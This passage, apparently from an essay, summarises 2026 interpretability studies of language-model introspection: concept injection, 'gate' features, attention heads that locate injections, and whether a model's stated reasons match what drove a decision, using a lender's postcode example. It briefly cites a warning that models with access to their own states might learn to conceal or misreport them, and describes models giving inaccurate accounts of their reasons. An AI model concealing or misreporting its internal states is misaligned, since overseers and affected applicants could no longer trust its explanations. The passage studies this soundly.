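
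### Which parts of the model produce the report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B comes to report an injected concept. The model has features, which the paper calls gates, that push it to answer "No" by default. An injection activates many other features in the layers just after it, and these suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

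For 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two concepts' patterns triggered detection in both directions. This is evidence against the idea that injections simply push the model towards "Yes" along one internal direction. If they did, reversing a pattern that triggered detection should stop it from doing so.

Macar and colleagues also found that models became able to tell trials with injections from normal trials when developers trained them on pairs of better and worse replies. Some of the same training may also hide this ability. Removing the internal direction behind refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Detection rates may therefore be low partly because models have been trained to deny having thoughts.

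In September 2026, Zou and colleagues reported a similar division of labour in three smaller models. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or injected nothing, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of each reply, so that the models could not learn anything from their own replies. The table shows the average results across six ways of labelling the positions.

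| Model | Injections located correctly | "None" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Random guessing would pick the correct position 10% of the time. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so accuracy would be lower for concepts in general.

Zou and colleagues traced the reports to individual attention heads, which draw on earlier tokens. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position it reported. When the researchers combined activity from two runs with injections at different positions, the model usually named the position from the run that supplied the later heads' activity. Redirecting those heads to another position could also make the model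 report that position, though less consistently in Gemma.

The reports therefore depend on a real but narrow internal route, and it is unclear how general that route is. Macar and colleagues asked a larger model a different question and found that no single attention layer mattered much.

Neither experiment shows whether a model's report on a decision comes from the process that made the decision. Atkinson and colleagues examined this question in October 2026 with their models trained on planted preferences. In the models that reported their preferences accurately, the components that mattered most for choosing and those that mattered most for reporting were both concentrated around layer 38. In the inaccurate models, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. This fits the finding that the accurate models stored the preferences earlier in the network.

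This is the most relevant evidence on a model's reasons, because the preferences determined real choices. Atkinson and colleagues treat a large overlap between choosing and reporting as good evidence for a report, but they don't treat a small overlap as strong evidence against it.

### From an injected concept to a reason

Concept injection gives good evidence that a model's statements about itself can depend on its internal activity and not just on the text. That weakens the claim that models have no access to what happens inside them. But a reason for a decision is harder to report than an injected concept.

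An injected concept stands out because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. If the lender's model gives weight to postcodes in every application, nothing unusual happens when it does so again. A mechanism that detects anomalies would therefore miss this habit, which is the kind of thing the applicant would be asking about.

She also needs to know more than which concepts were active, since the model probably represents her postcode whether or not it affects the decision. To give the postcode as its reason, the model would have to detect that the postcode had made a difference. Detecting "bread" doesn't require this, and the model that accepted "bread" as its own word was wrong about why it had said it.

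Better introspection wouldn't guarantee honest explanations. Lindsey warns that a model with reliable access to its own states might learn to conceal or misreport them.

A more direct test would change the cause of a decision without changing the text. In half of the runs, researchers could strengthen the postcode's internal influence enough to decide borderline applications. They would ask the model in every run whether the postcode had affected the result. To pass, the model would have to answer more accurately than another model guessing from the same text. The researchers would also have to rule out that the change had only made the model more likely to talk about postcodes, as injecting "bread" makes it talk about bread.
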